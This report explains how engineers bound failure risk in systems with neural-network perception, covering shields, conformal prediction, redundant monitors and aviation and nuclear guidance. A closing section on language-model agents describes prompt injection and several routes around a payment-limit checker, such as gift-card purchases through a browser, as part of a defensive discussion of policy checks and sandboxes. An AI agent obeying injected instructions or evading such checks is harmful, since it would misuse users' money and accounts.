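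What they do prove concerns a system with perfect perception. If it starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.01, the total risk over 100 steps is 63%, because limiting the risk of each action still lets small risks add up. Looking further ahead when building the shield does not improve this figure. Keeping the total below 1% over 100 steps requires a λ of about 10⁻⁴. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so keeping the hourly total below 10⁻⁹ would require a λ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, even without allowing for perception errors.

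Earlier probabilistic shields compared each action with the safest one available. This always leaves the system at least one allowed action, but it doesn't bound the overall risk, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. A fixed threshold λ makes such a bound possible, but it sometimes rules out every action.

#### The taxiing aircraft

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot, which stood in for an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway using a camera. A neural network assigned each image one of five positions across the taxiway and one of three headings, making 15 states. The controller could go left, right or straight on. The system failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far. It got stuck if the shield allowed no action, for example when the predicted set included positions that required steering in opposite directions.

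Raising the coverage from 95% to 99.5% made failures less likely but enlarged the predicted sets, so the system got stuck more often. It completed more runs at 95% coverage than a system whose shield relied on the network's best guess, but fewer at higher coverage. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and call for help when it gets stuck, but not every system can.

The settings were far from what a strict safety target would need. At the lowest λ, 0.1, the theorem would allow a 96% chance of failure over the longest runs, which had 30 steps, even with perfect perception. The researchers used 825 of their 5,500 images (15%) for calibration, which is too few to support a miss rate below about one in 800.

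### Intervals on the network's error rates

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids part of the exchangeability problem by estimating the network's error rate separately for each true state. A new shield alters how often the aircraft is near the left edge of the taxiway, but it should not alter how often the network mistakes the left edge for the centre when the aircraft is there.

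Their shield also remembers what it has seen. It maintains a belief, which is a probability for each state given all the actions and network outputs so far. The procedure has five steps:

1. On labelled images, engineers count how often the network gives each output in each true state and put an exact Clopper–Pearson interval around each rate.
2. At run time, the shield stores a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state, because uncertain error rates make the belief uncertain too.
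3. After each action, it updates these bounds using a model of how the system moves, which it assumes to be exact.
4. After each network output, it applies Bayes' theorem across all the error rates that the intervals permit. The exact set of possible beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to track, so the shield solves a series of linear optimisation problems to find a simpler set that contains it.
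5. It allows an action only if, under every belief in that set, the action has a probability of at least β of being one that the perfect-perception shield would allow.

Scarbro and Mangal work through a case with two states, which could stand for a clear road and a blocked one. The shield starts with a probability of between 0.4 and 0.6 that the road is clear. The network then reports "clear", which it does 70–90% of the time on clear roads and 20–40% of the time on blocked ones. The least favourable combination gives

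(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the most favourable gives 0.87. If accelerating is safe only on a clear road, a shield with β = 0.6 forbids it. A shield that used the middle of each range would put the probability at about 0.73 and allow it.

The guarantee has two layers. With confidence 1 − δ over the labelled data, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)^H,

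where γ is the lowest probability that an action allowed by the perfect-perception shield keeps the system in its safe set for one more step. All the intervals have to be right at once, so the chances of each being wrong must add up to no more than δ. For 16 states and 16 possible outputs there are 256 intervals. If δ is 0.05 and they share it equally, each may be wrong about once in 5,000 times. Even if the network never makes a particular error in 1,000 images of a state, the upper limit for that error is then 0.9%. Bringing it down to one in a million would take about 9 million images of every state.

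The guarantee is weak over long periods. For the taxiing aircraft, with β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is only 36%, whereas the simulated aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs. Guaranteeing a failure probability of one in a million over those 20 steps would require β to be within 5 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, so the shield would block every action unless the state was known with almost complete certainty.

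The guarantee also lapses if something new, such as snow, raises an error rate above its interval.

#### Four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared the interval shield with a simpler one that uses a single best estimate of each error rate. The table shows the setting at which each shield had the fewest failures across 200 simulated runs.

| Task | States | Network outputs | Interval shield: failed / stuck / safe | Best-estimate shield: failed / stuck / safe |
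|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | 16 | 16 | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% |
| Crossing a grid with obstacles | 50 | 3 | 5.5% / 80.5% / 14% | 16% / 52.5% / 31.5% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 82 | 82 | too slow to run | 1.5% / 0% / 98.5% |
| Crossing a grid with limited fuel | 344 | 29 | too slow to run | 0% / 84% / 16% |

The interval shield had fewer failures on both tasks it could handle. On the obstacle grid, where 50 states share three outputs, this was largely because it got stuck. On the pole task, each output nearly identifies the state, so even a shield that used only the latest output did well.

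They also tested the conformal shield, using the perception data from the earlier taxiing study.

| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal | 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval | β = 0.9 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Best estimate | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At high coverage, the conformal shield prevented failures mainly by stopping nearly every run. Unlike the other two shields, it ignores the history of outputs and treats a barely possible state like a likely one. The comparison assumed that calibration data matched real use, so it did not test whether the interval shield works better when the system's behaviour changes. None of the shields came near the failure rates that regulators ask for, though the tasks were deliberately hard.

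Computing time also limits the interval shield, which took an average of 83 milliseconds per decision for the taxiing aircraft, compared with about 0.01 milliseconds for the best-estimate shield. That is just fast enough for a controller that acts ten times a second, but the task has only 16 states. 82 states were too many for the interval shield, and the vehicle model with 100 distances and 50 speeds has 5,000. A faster version samples possible beliefs instead of enclosing them all. It ran on all four tasks and took 384 milliseconds per decision on the largest, but it lacks the guarantee because it can miss the worst belief.

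### From errors per image to failures per hour

The interval shield applies Bayes' theorem as if each network output were independent evidence about the current state. Suppose a network reports a clear road for 1% of images with an obstacle and 99% of images without one. Each "clear" report divides the odds of an obstacle by 99, so three in a row divide them by nearly a million. But if the network misses a lorry with a mirror finish in every image, the second and third reports add no information. The odds should then fall only 99-fold, so the shield underestimates the chance of an obstacle by counting the same mistake three times.

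How an error rate per image translates into a collision rate depends on the same question. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the vehicle needs 35 m to stop, and it brakes when the estimated distance is 40 m or less. It travels 2 m between images. Suppose it receives images at 40, 38 and 36 m from the obstacle, and continues braking once it has started. It hits the obstacle only if the network misses it in all three images, because by the next image, at 34 m, the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

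Let p be the chance of a miss in any one image and r the chance that a miss follows a miss. The chance of a collision on one approach is

p × r × r.

With p = 0.01 and five approaches an hour, this gives:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss, r | Collisions per approach | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.0125 |
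| 90% | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.04 |
| 100% (errors last the whole approach) | 10⁻² | 0.05 |

The error rate per image is the same in every row, but the collision rate varies by a factor of 10,000. The lower rows are more realistic for a camera because its successive images are far from independent.

To reach 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour, the vehicle may have at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ collisions per approach. If errors are independent, the network can miss the obstacle in one image in 1,700, and about 5,000 unrelated test images without a miss would show this at 95% confidence. If errors last for the whole approach, the network can miss only one obstacle in 5 billion, and showing this would take 15 billion approaches without a miss. A safety claim based on the 5,000 images would therefore depend almost entirely on errors being independent. Unrelated images provide no evidence of that, so engineers have to test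 on image sequences.

Persistence has the opposite effect when a single bad image is enough to cause harm, for example by making the vehicle swerve around a nonexistent obstacle. At ten images a second and an error rate of one in a million, independent errors cause 0.036 such swerves an hour, or one every 28 hours. If the errors come in runs of 100 images and each run causes one swerve, the rate falls to one every 2,800 hours. Requiring several images to agree before the vehicle acts protects against brief errors, but it delays braking and does little against long runs of them.

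### Learned safe sets

So far the safe set has been correct, and only the vehicle's position within it has been uncertain. The wet-road formula, d ≥ 0.5v + v²/10, comes from physics, but for more complicated systems nobody can calculate the boundary. The standard method divides each variable into a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about seven variables, according to *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026).

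Engineers can instead train a neural network to estimate the smallest safety margin that the system will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. A filter lets the planner act while this estimate is above a threshold and otherwise switches to a learned backup policy. Such a filter can fail even with exact state information, because the network may overestimate the margin or the backup policy may not achieve it. The rule is also no longer interpretable, for the same reason as the learned risk score in the first section.

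Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) apply conformal prediction twice in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*. For the first use, they simulate the backup policy from sampled states and record how far the network overestimated the margin that the policy achieved. The filter subtracts a high quantile of these overestimates from the network's estimate, so it hands control to the backup policy earlier. The earlier handover changes which states the system visits, and the researchers acknowledge that the calibration data may no longer be representative.

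They then run the finished system from new starting states and calibrate on whole runs. Nothing changes after this stage, so the data represent the system in use, provided that the starting states and surroundings do too. The final guarantee comes from this stage, which is essentially an ordinary test of the complete system. It would still be valid if the first stage had gone badly, though the test would then show more failures. The conformal shield for the taxiing aircraft has no such final stage.

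A filter can also adjust its threshold during use. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* does this with the adaptive method described earlier, so it limits only the long-run share of steps on which the predicted safety value is too optimistic. Its designers describe this guarantee as soft rather than hard. They tested it on a simulated car that had to reach goals using camera images while avoiding obstacles:

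| Controller | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive threshold, 50% target | 54 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive threshold, 10% target | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter greatly reduced the number of unsafe steps, but both filters prevented the car from reaching most of its goals. A step counted as unsafe when the learned network gave the state a value below zero, so the same network supplied the rule and was used to measure compliance with it. If the network cannot detect a certain kind of danger, neither the adjustment nor the score will reflect it.

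Hu's experiment counted actual failures and how many of them came from wrong inferences. A simulated vehicle met a person crossing the road, either on foot or on a Segway. It inferred from the person's movements whether they were walking or riding and where they were heading, and its learned safe set depended on those inferences. The person followed a policy that other software had trained to cause accidents, partly by moving ambiguously.

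In 20,000 simulated encounters of 10 seconds each, the vehicle failed 438 times, by hitting the person or leaving the road. It failed in 338 of the 475 encounters where its inference was wrong (71%) and in 100 of the 19,525 where its inference was right (0.5%). A wrong inference made failure about 140 times as likely.

Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the start of an encounter whether the inference would be reliable. The vehicle uses the learned filter only if the classifier predicts that the inference will be reliable. Otherwise, it switches to a more cautious filter or returns control to a human driver. Of another 20,000 encounters that passed this check, 107 were failures, and the inference was wrong in 101 of those.

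| | All starts in the learned safe set | Starts where the classifier trusts the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 encounters | 438 | 107 |
| Certified chance of staying safe | 97.34% | 99.21% |

Both certificates hold with 99.999% confidence. The second already accounts for the classifier's mistakes, because Hu counted failures among the encounters that the classifier accepted. However, the vehicle rejected about 5% of starts, and the second certificate does not cover what happens in those.

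Both certificates apply only to people who behave like the simulated one. Hu expects less hostile people to cause no more failures, which is plausible, but the guarantee doesn't cover this. At the same confidence, 20,000 encounters with no failures would have certified a failure probability no lower than about 6 × 10⁻⁴. Certifying a probability of one in a million would take 11.5 million encounters with no failures.

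## Combining tested and verified components

A test of 20,000 encounters cannot certify a failure rate of one in a million, so engineers often add a second component and rely on one to work when the other fails. The chance that both miss an obstacle equals the product of their individual miss rates only if they fail independently. In that case, two components that each miss one obstacle in a thousand would both miss only one in a million.

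### Why failure probabilities do not multiply

Suppose the vehicle has two neural networks, A and B, each with its own camera, and brakes if either reports an obstacle. One approach in 100 is hard, perhaps because of fog. Each network misses the obstacle on a tenth of the hard approaches and on none of the others.

| Approaches | Share | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
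| Hard | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |

Both networks fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of approaches, a hundred times the product of their failure probabilities. Even this figure assumes that they fail independently in fog. If they missed the same obstacles in fog, they would fail together on 10⁻³ of approaches, and the second network would not reduce the failure rate.

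In general, the probability that both fail is

pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where pfd is a component's failure probability per demand and θ is its chance of failing on a particular demand, which Littlewood and Rushby call the demand's difficulty. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both components. Here it is 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶, so it accounts for 99% of the joint failures. It can also be negative. If B were a radar that worked in fog and failed only in tunnels, where A worked, the two would never fail together.

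Picking components with different weaknesses therefore helps, but engineers can rarely say by how much. To support a claim of 10⁻⁶, they would have to know the covariance to within about 10⁻⁶, and Butler and Finelli's objection that measuring joint failures takes an equally long test applies again. In experiments, separately written programs did not fail independently. Airbus flight-control systems have apparently had no critical failure in service where they used differently designed software. But *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) points out that such a record could also mean that the individual programs hardly ever fail. Two neural networks trained on the same images are probably worse candidates than two separately written programs, because a gap in the training data would weaken both.

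### When the second component may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply. The second component, B, has to be so simple that it may be perfect. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability of imperfection, meaning the chance that B has any fault that could ever make it fail. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Either component can make the system safe, so the system fails only if both fail.
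2. A perfect B never fails. Every system failure therefore requires A to fail and B to be imperfect, so Pr(system fails) ≤ Pr(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. The right-hand side equals Pr(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B.
4. B either had a fault or did not before the demand arrived. Learning that it has one does not change the chance that A fails on this demand, so Pr(A fails, given that B is imperfect) = p_A.
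5. Therefore Pr(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Step 2 is pessimistic, because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does.

Zhao and colleagues explain step 4 with two urns. The first holds a ball for every demand the system could receive, coloured black if A gets that demand wrong. The second holds a ball for every program that B's developers could have produced by the same process, coloured black if the program is imperfect. Someone draws a ball from each urn. The colour of the first ball doesn't affect the colour of the second, and the system can fail only if both are black.

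Suppose that B is a second neural network. It almost certainly fails on some input, so p_B is close to 1 and the bound is barely better than p_A. Replacing p_B with B's failure probability would make step 4 false, because B's failure on a demand suggests that the demand is hard. In the fog example, A fails on 10⁻³ of all approaches but on a tenth of those where B fails, so the joint probability is again 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴.

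A simple B can have the same problem because of its sensor. Suppose B is a laser rangefinder wired to the brakes, and engineers have proved its logic correct. If fog hides a tenth of obstacles from the laser too, the pair fails as often as the two networks did. The proof covers the logic, but whether the laser detects an obstacle varies from one demand to the next.

### Perfect, or nearly

The probability of imperfection is useful over long periods because the guarantee it gives does not weaken with time. A component with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect has at least a 99.9% chance of never failing, however long it runs. By contrast, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand gave the vehicle a 92% chance of at least one collision in its working life.

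But a fault would affect every copy at once. With p_A = 10⁻⁴ and p_B = 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁷. A million vehicles meet 25 billion demands in their working lives, so the bound allows an average of 2,500 collisions. That average combines a 99.9% chance of no collisions with a 0.1% chance of a shared fault that could allow up to 2.5 million. A regulator might reasonably treat that risk differently from 2,500 scattered accidents.

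The evidence for perfection must come mostly from analysis. Littlewood and Rushby suggest combining a formal specification, a computer-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. They consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. A program with a valid proof may still be imperfect because the specification may be wrong. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim of perfection, and developers must then replace the component.

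Passing more tests may add surprisingly little. Zhao and colleagues report from earlier work that, for some prior beliefs, even an infinite run of successes does not raise confidence in perfection. The program may instead have a fault so rare that the tests never trigger it. They therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, which means a failure probability of at most some tiny ε. If p_B is now the chance that B falls short of this, then

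Pr(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

The argument works because quasi-perfection, like perfection, is a property of the whole program and does not vary between demands. If ε is 10⁻⁴, a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year has a 99% chance of operating for 50 years without failing.

A neural network can in principle be quasi-perfect, so this version could apply to a learned B. The vehicle faces 25,000 demands in its life, so a 99% chance of never failing requires ε = 4 × 10⁻⁷. Supporting that figure by testing alone, at 95% confidence, takes about 7.5 million approaches without a failure. If an assessor is then 95% sure that B is quasi-perfect, and p_A = 10⁻³, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% of doubt.

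### Causes that both components share

So far we have treated p_A and p_B as known. In practice an assessor is uncertain about both, and the two uncertainties may be related. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the system had to do, which would also make B more likely to fail.

Littlewood and Rushby gather such worries into a common-cause term, C. It is the assessor's probability that some shared fault, such as a bad sensor or a mistaken requirement, defeats both components. They assume the worst, that the system then fails on every demand. With P_A and P_B as the assessor's average values for the two probabilities,

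Pr(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

which is slightly less than C + P_A × P_B.

| P_A | P_B | Product | Bound with C = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first row is Littlewood and Rushby's cautious example, and they consider the values in the last row feasible too. Making the product a thousand times smaller only halves the bound. In the second row, C already makes up 99% of the bound.

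The value of 10⁻⁵ for C comes from the British practice of claim limits. UK assessors commonly refuse to accept a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, whatever the evidence, and guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby think the chance of a real common cause could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷ when two components share almost nothing, but they keep C at 10⁻⁵ so that it also covers any connection between the assessor's doubts.

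They suggest that the result may mean either that claims far below 10⁻⁵ deserve suspicion or that their method is too crude for such claims because it puts two different things into one number. In a later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo, the assessor avoids C by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This needs no assumption about how the doubts are connected, but it leaves a 15% chance that the claim is wrong, which is a much larger problem than C for somebody who wants the probability of failure on the next demand.

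For a system with a learned predictor, C may be well above 10⁻⁵. If both components use a camera network whose errors would cause a collision on one approach in 10,000, the pair fails at least that often. Conventional software can have the same weakness. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software used a poor algorithm to remove false spikes from readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. That software had no diverse backup, and Littlewood and Rushby cite the case as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

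### The Sizewell B reactor

The idea grew out of the difficulty of assessing the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The secondary system is simple, hard-wired equipment, but the primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code and has many other functions, including testing its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults.

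The overall target of 10⁻⁷ is the product of 10⁻³ for the first system and 10⁻⁴ for the second. If both figures are failure probabilities, multiplying them assumes independence, which nobody had shown. If the second is the chance that the hard-wired system has any design fault, the derivation above justifies the multiplication. (Worn-out parts need a separate calculation, but engineers understand those failures better.)

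The target still leaves no room for shared causes. With C at 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times too high. Even with C at 10⁻⁷, the lowest value that Littlewood and Rushby suggest, the bound is twice the target. But the reactor has an advantage over the vehicle, because its protection systems respond to physical quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow rate, and engineers can give each component different ones to measure.

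### Monitors that run all the time

A shutdown system waits for a demand, whereas a vehicle's planner drives continuously, with a monitor that steps in if the planner breaks a safety rule. For this arrangement Littlewood and Rushby replace the failure probability of A with a failure rate F_A, in violations per hour. By the same steps as before,

rate of undetected violations ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1,

where P_B1 is the chance that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a violation, and M₁ is the rate of undetected violations caused by parts that both share.

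Suppose the planner alone would cause one collision per 10,000 hours, and P_B1 is 10⁻³. If the planner and monitor share no causes of failure, adding the monitor reduces the collision rate from 10⁻⁴ per hour to 10⁻⁷. But if a tenth of the planner's collisions begin with a distance error that also causes the monitor to fail, M₁ is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the monitor reduces the collision rate only about tenfold.

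Littlewood and Rushby argue that this version does not need C. The planner's developers work from detailed software requirements, while the monitor checks properties taken directly from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe. A mistake in the requirements should therefore not carry over to the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby also expect good design to keep M₁ small, which is realistic if the monitor has its own simple sensor.

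### The price of false alarms

A monitor can also act when nothing is wrong, and here the planner offers no protection. The rate of false alarms is at most

M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2,

where P_B2 is the chance that the monitor has a fault that could cause false alarms, F_B2 is how often it would raise them if it had one, and M₂ is the rate due to shared parts. Multiplying each rate by the cost of the event gives the total risk.

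If an imperfect monitor would brake for no reason once in ten hours, and P_B2 is 10⁻³, the expected rate of false stops is 10⁻⁴ per hour. The table measures risk in collisions per hour, or the equivalent.

| Arrangement | Missed violations | False stops | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Monitor; a false stop is a hundredth as bad as a collision | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
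| Monitor; a false stop is as bad as a collision | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ |
| As in the second row, but the camera network also reports a nonexistent obstacle every 100 hours | 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.011 × 10⁻⁴ |

The monitor is clearly worth having in a car park, but it achieves nothing on a motorway, where a sudden stop may cause a pile-up. In the last row, M₂ alone cancels the benefit, even though the false stops are mild and the monitor's logic is almost certainly sound.

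Littlewood and Rushby say P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if false alarms have serious consequences. A value around 10⁻³ may be enough if failure-free tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm. The claim can also be weaker if the response to a false alarm is less disruptive. For example, a false warning about fuel distribution only requires an airline crew to spend some time on a standard troubleshooting procedure.

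In shutdown systems like Sizewell B's, either component can trigger a shutdown alone, so either can cause a false alarm. A false alarm can happen at any time, whereas the chance of missing a real emergency applies only when one occurs, perhaps twice a year.

### Proving one region and testing the rest

The arrangements so far put two components to work on the same demand. Engineers can instead divide the demands, proving that the system is safe in some situations and testing it in the others. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose this for robots, vehicles and other machines controlled by AI. They choose a set of situations Ω and require that

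- the system never fails in Ω, by proof, and
- the probability of meeting a situation outside Ω and failing in it is below a threshold θ.

Their examples of θ range from 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft.

If a share w of demands falls outside Ω and the system fails on a share r of those, its failure probability is w × r. Suppose the proof covers 99% of the vehicle's approaches, so w is 0.01. To claim an overall failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the engineers need to show only that r is at most 10⁻⁴, which takes about 30,000 failure-free tests outside Ω instead of three million across all approaches.

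The saving is smaller than it looks. The 30,000 tests have to represent the difficult 1% as it occurs in real life, and on real roads a vehicle would have to make three million approaches to encounter that many. A simulator can produce them directly, but then its errors count. He and colleagues bound the risk outside Ω by adding four terms:

observed failure rate + sampling error + error in the simulated system + error in the simulated surroundings.

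The proposal's proof shows that dividing the situations reduces only the sampling error. The two simulator errors stay the same because situations in Ω never contributed to them. For a claim of 10⁻⁹, each of those errors must also be below 10⁻⁹. The proposal offers research directions for measuring them, but no method that reaches that level.

The engineers also have to know w. A share of 1% is easy to check, since about a hundred of 10,000 real approaches would fall outside Ω. To show at 95% confidence that w is at most 10⁻⁵, they would need about 300,000 real approaches with none outside Ω.

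The harder premise to satisfy is the proof of safety inside Ω. Suppose Ω contains every approach in daylight on a dry road. The engineers would have to prove that the camera network judges distance correctly on all of them, which nobody can do. They could instead define Ω as every approach on which the network overestimates distance by no more than the controller's margin and the brakes work as modelled. A shield can guarantee safety there, but w is then essentially the probability of a larger overestimate, which engineers can only learn from data, as in the previous section. The division adds one useful refinement, because r accounts for large errors that do not end in a collision.

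He et al. suggest describing situations with fewer variables to make proofs feasible, and accept that this may leave out some rare cases. If one of those cases lies inside Ω, the region the proof covers, the proof is wrong about it and the tests outside Ω will never reveal the mistake. In Littlewood and Rushby's arrangement, a flaw in the verified component causes harm only when the tested component also fails. Here nothing backs up the proof, so engineers should also test inside Ω, but a strict claim about the proof's mistakes would need as many tests as they had hoped to avoid.

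### What guidance accepts in 2026

Aviation guidance already gives credit for monitors around conventional software. In guidelines that Littlewood and Rushby cite, a system that needs Level A, the highest level of development assurance, can combine a Level C main component with a Level A monitor.

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) takes a similar approach to learned components. It advises designers to make AI elements less critical, for example by using safety monitors built with traditional techniques to limit what the whole system can do. Like the FAA, it relies on disciplined development rather than exhaustive testing. It advises that early applications should use models that stay fixed after training, within a defined range of operating conditions. It mentions safety nets, manual overrides and kill switches as ways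 to make up for missing assurance in drones outside the full certification process. The notice does not specify how much a monitor reduces the required reliability of the AI, so each applicant for a certified aircraft has to agree an approach with the authority.

Europe's rules for AI in civil aviation are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published them in November 2025 and had not responded to the public comments by September 2026. The specifications cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and a second proposal will adapt them to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as deliberately limiting, at first, how critical an AI system may be,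 and ruling out continuous learning in safety-related systems. Adding a monitor is therefore not yet enough, in general, to permit a neural network to control a critical function.

A separate concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August, covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Without a person to take over, the system would have to rely more on its technical fallback.

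ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard in development, separates the learned part of a system from the rest. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) define a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need, assured as a single entity. The same system can also include traditional hardware and software, so developers could still assure a conventional monitor by conventional methods.

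The nuclear sector is moving towards a similar approach. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system before those of the AI component. It concludes that justifying a system that keeps learning in operation is probably infeasible in most cases.

ISO/PAS 8800 has given car makers guidance specific to AI since 2024. The older ISO 26262, the general standard for electronic safety in cars, lets engineers place the strictest requirement on one of two redundant elements and develop the other under ordinary quality management, provided the two are sufficiently independent. A simple monitor with its own sensor could meet that condition, but one that takes its distances from the camera network it checks would be unlikely to. The consultancy Critical Systems Labs expects car makers to update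 their models every few months or even weeks instead of every few years. A monitor that relies on the network's estimates would need a new error bound after each update.

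## Language-model agents: permission rules and estimated probabilities of harm

A language-model agent reads text, such as a user's request, a web page or an inbox, and acts by calling software tools that send email, edit files or move money. It is easier to monitor than the vehicle in one respect, because a tool call to pay £400 into a certain account contains the exact amount and account, whereas the vehicle's monitor has to estimate the distance to an obstacle. But many of the harms an agent could do, such as deceiving somebody, depend on the meaning of its words, which no field in a tool call records.

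### Checking calls outside the model

An agent receives its instructions and its data in the same form, as text. A web page or an email can therefore contain sentences written to redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection. A policy check limits the damage in four steps:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. A separate program, which the model cannot alter, reads the name of the tool, the arguments and any records it keeps of earlier calls.
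3. It compares them with a policy that somebody wrote in advance.
4. It runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The program never reads the model's reasons, so a persuasive argument has no effect on it.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, even when it runs code it has just written. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests and refuses any that the policy does not permit. For some kinds of traffic, it can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor holds the real passwords and keys and adds them to a request only after approving it, so the agent never has them and cannot leak them.

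*Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. Every call must meet the conditions of its tool, the plan must never get stuck, and every possible route through it must obey the policy. In one example, the agent looks up a reservation and a number of hours, then decides whether to cancel. The verifier confirms that these results satisfy the conditions of the cancellation tool. The verification assumes that each tool works as described.

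### A payment limit

Suppose a user allows an agent to pay out at most £500 a day. The checker keeps a running total s of the day's payments and allows a new payment a only if

s + a ≤ 500.

The total starts at zero and grows only through payments that pass this test, so it can never exceed £500. This holds for any model and any text it reads, including text from an attacker. The claim has no ε or δ because it involves no estimates.

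The checker still has to be programmed correctly. A limit of £500 per payment, without the running total, would allow twenty payments of £500. If the total is £300 and the checker compares two payments of £200 with it at the same moment, both pass and the total reaches £700. A negative payment would reduce the total and so allow a larger payment afterwards. An agent that can also use a web browser might buy gift cards with a stored bank card, without going through the checker. But these are faults in a small conventional program, so engineers can look for them and prove that they are absent, as they can for the simple monitors of the previous section.

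The rule is silent about where the money goes. An agent that sends £499 to a fraudster has obeyed it.

### Proving that one policy permits no more than another

Agents on long tasks often need permissions that nobody foresaw, and someone has to decide whether to grant them. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces the use of formal logic for this decision. OpenShell's policy prover takes a proposed policy and the operator's boundary. It either proves that the policy stays within the boundary or returns a specific action that would exceed it.

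Let B(x) be true if the boundary permits call x, and N(x) if the new policy does. A program called a solver searches for an x that makes

N(x) and not B(x)

true. If no such x exists, the new policy permits nothing that the boundary forbids.

If the boundary allows payments of up to £500 to approved suppliers, and the agent proposes "up to £200 to anyone, or up to £500 to approved suppliers", the solver might return a payment of £150 to an unapproved account, which the proposal allows but the boundary doesn't. If the agent instead proposes "up to £200 to approved suppliers", there is no such payment, because it would have to be both at most £200 and above £500, or go to a recipient who is both approved and unapproved. This argument covers every amount and every recipient, which no number of test payments could do.

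Mistakes in a policy are easy to make and hard to spot. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a similar checker, for a rule language called CEL, that can test whether two versions of a rule are equivalent. In its example, a rule allows a program to use network ports 80 and 443 in production systems, and an agent shortens the rule. If the shorter version were "in production and port 80, or port 443", it would open port 443 everywhere, so the two versions would not be equivalent.

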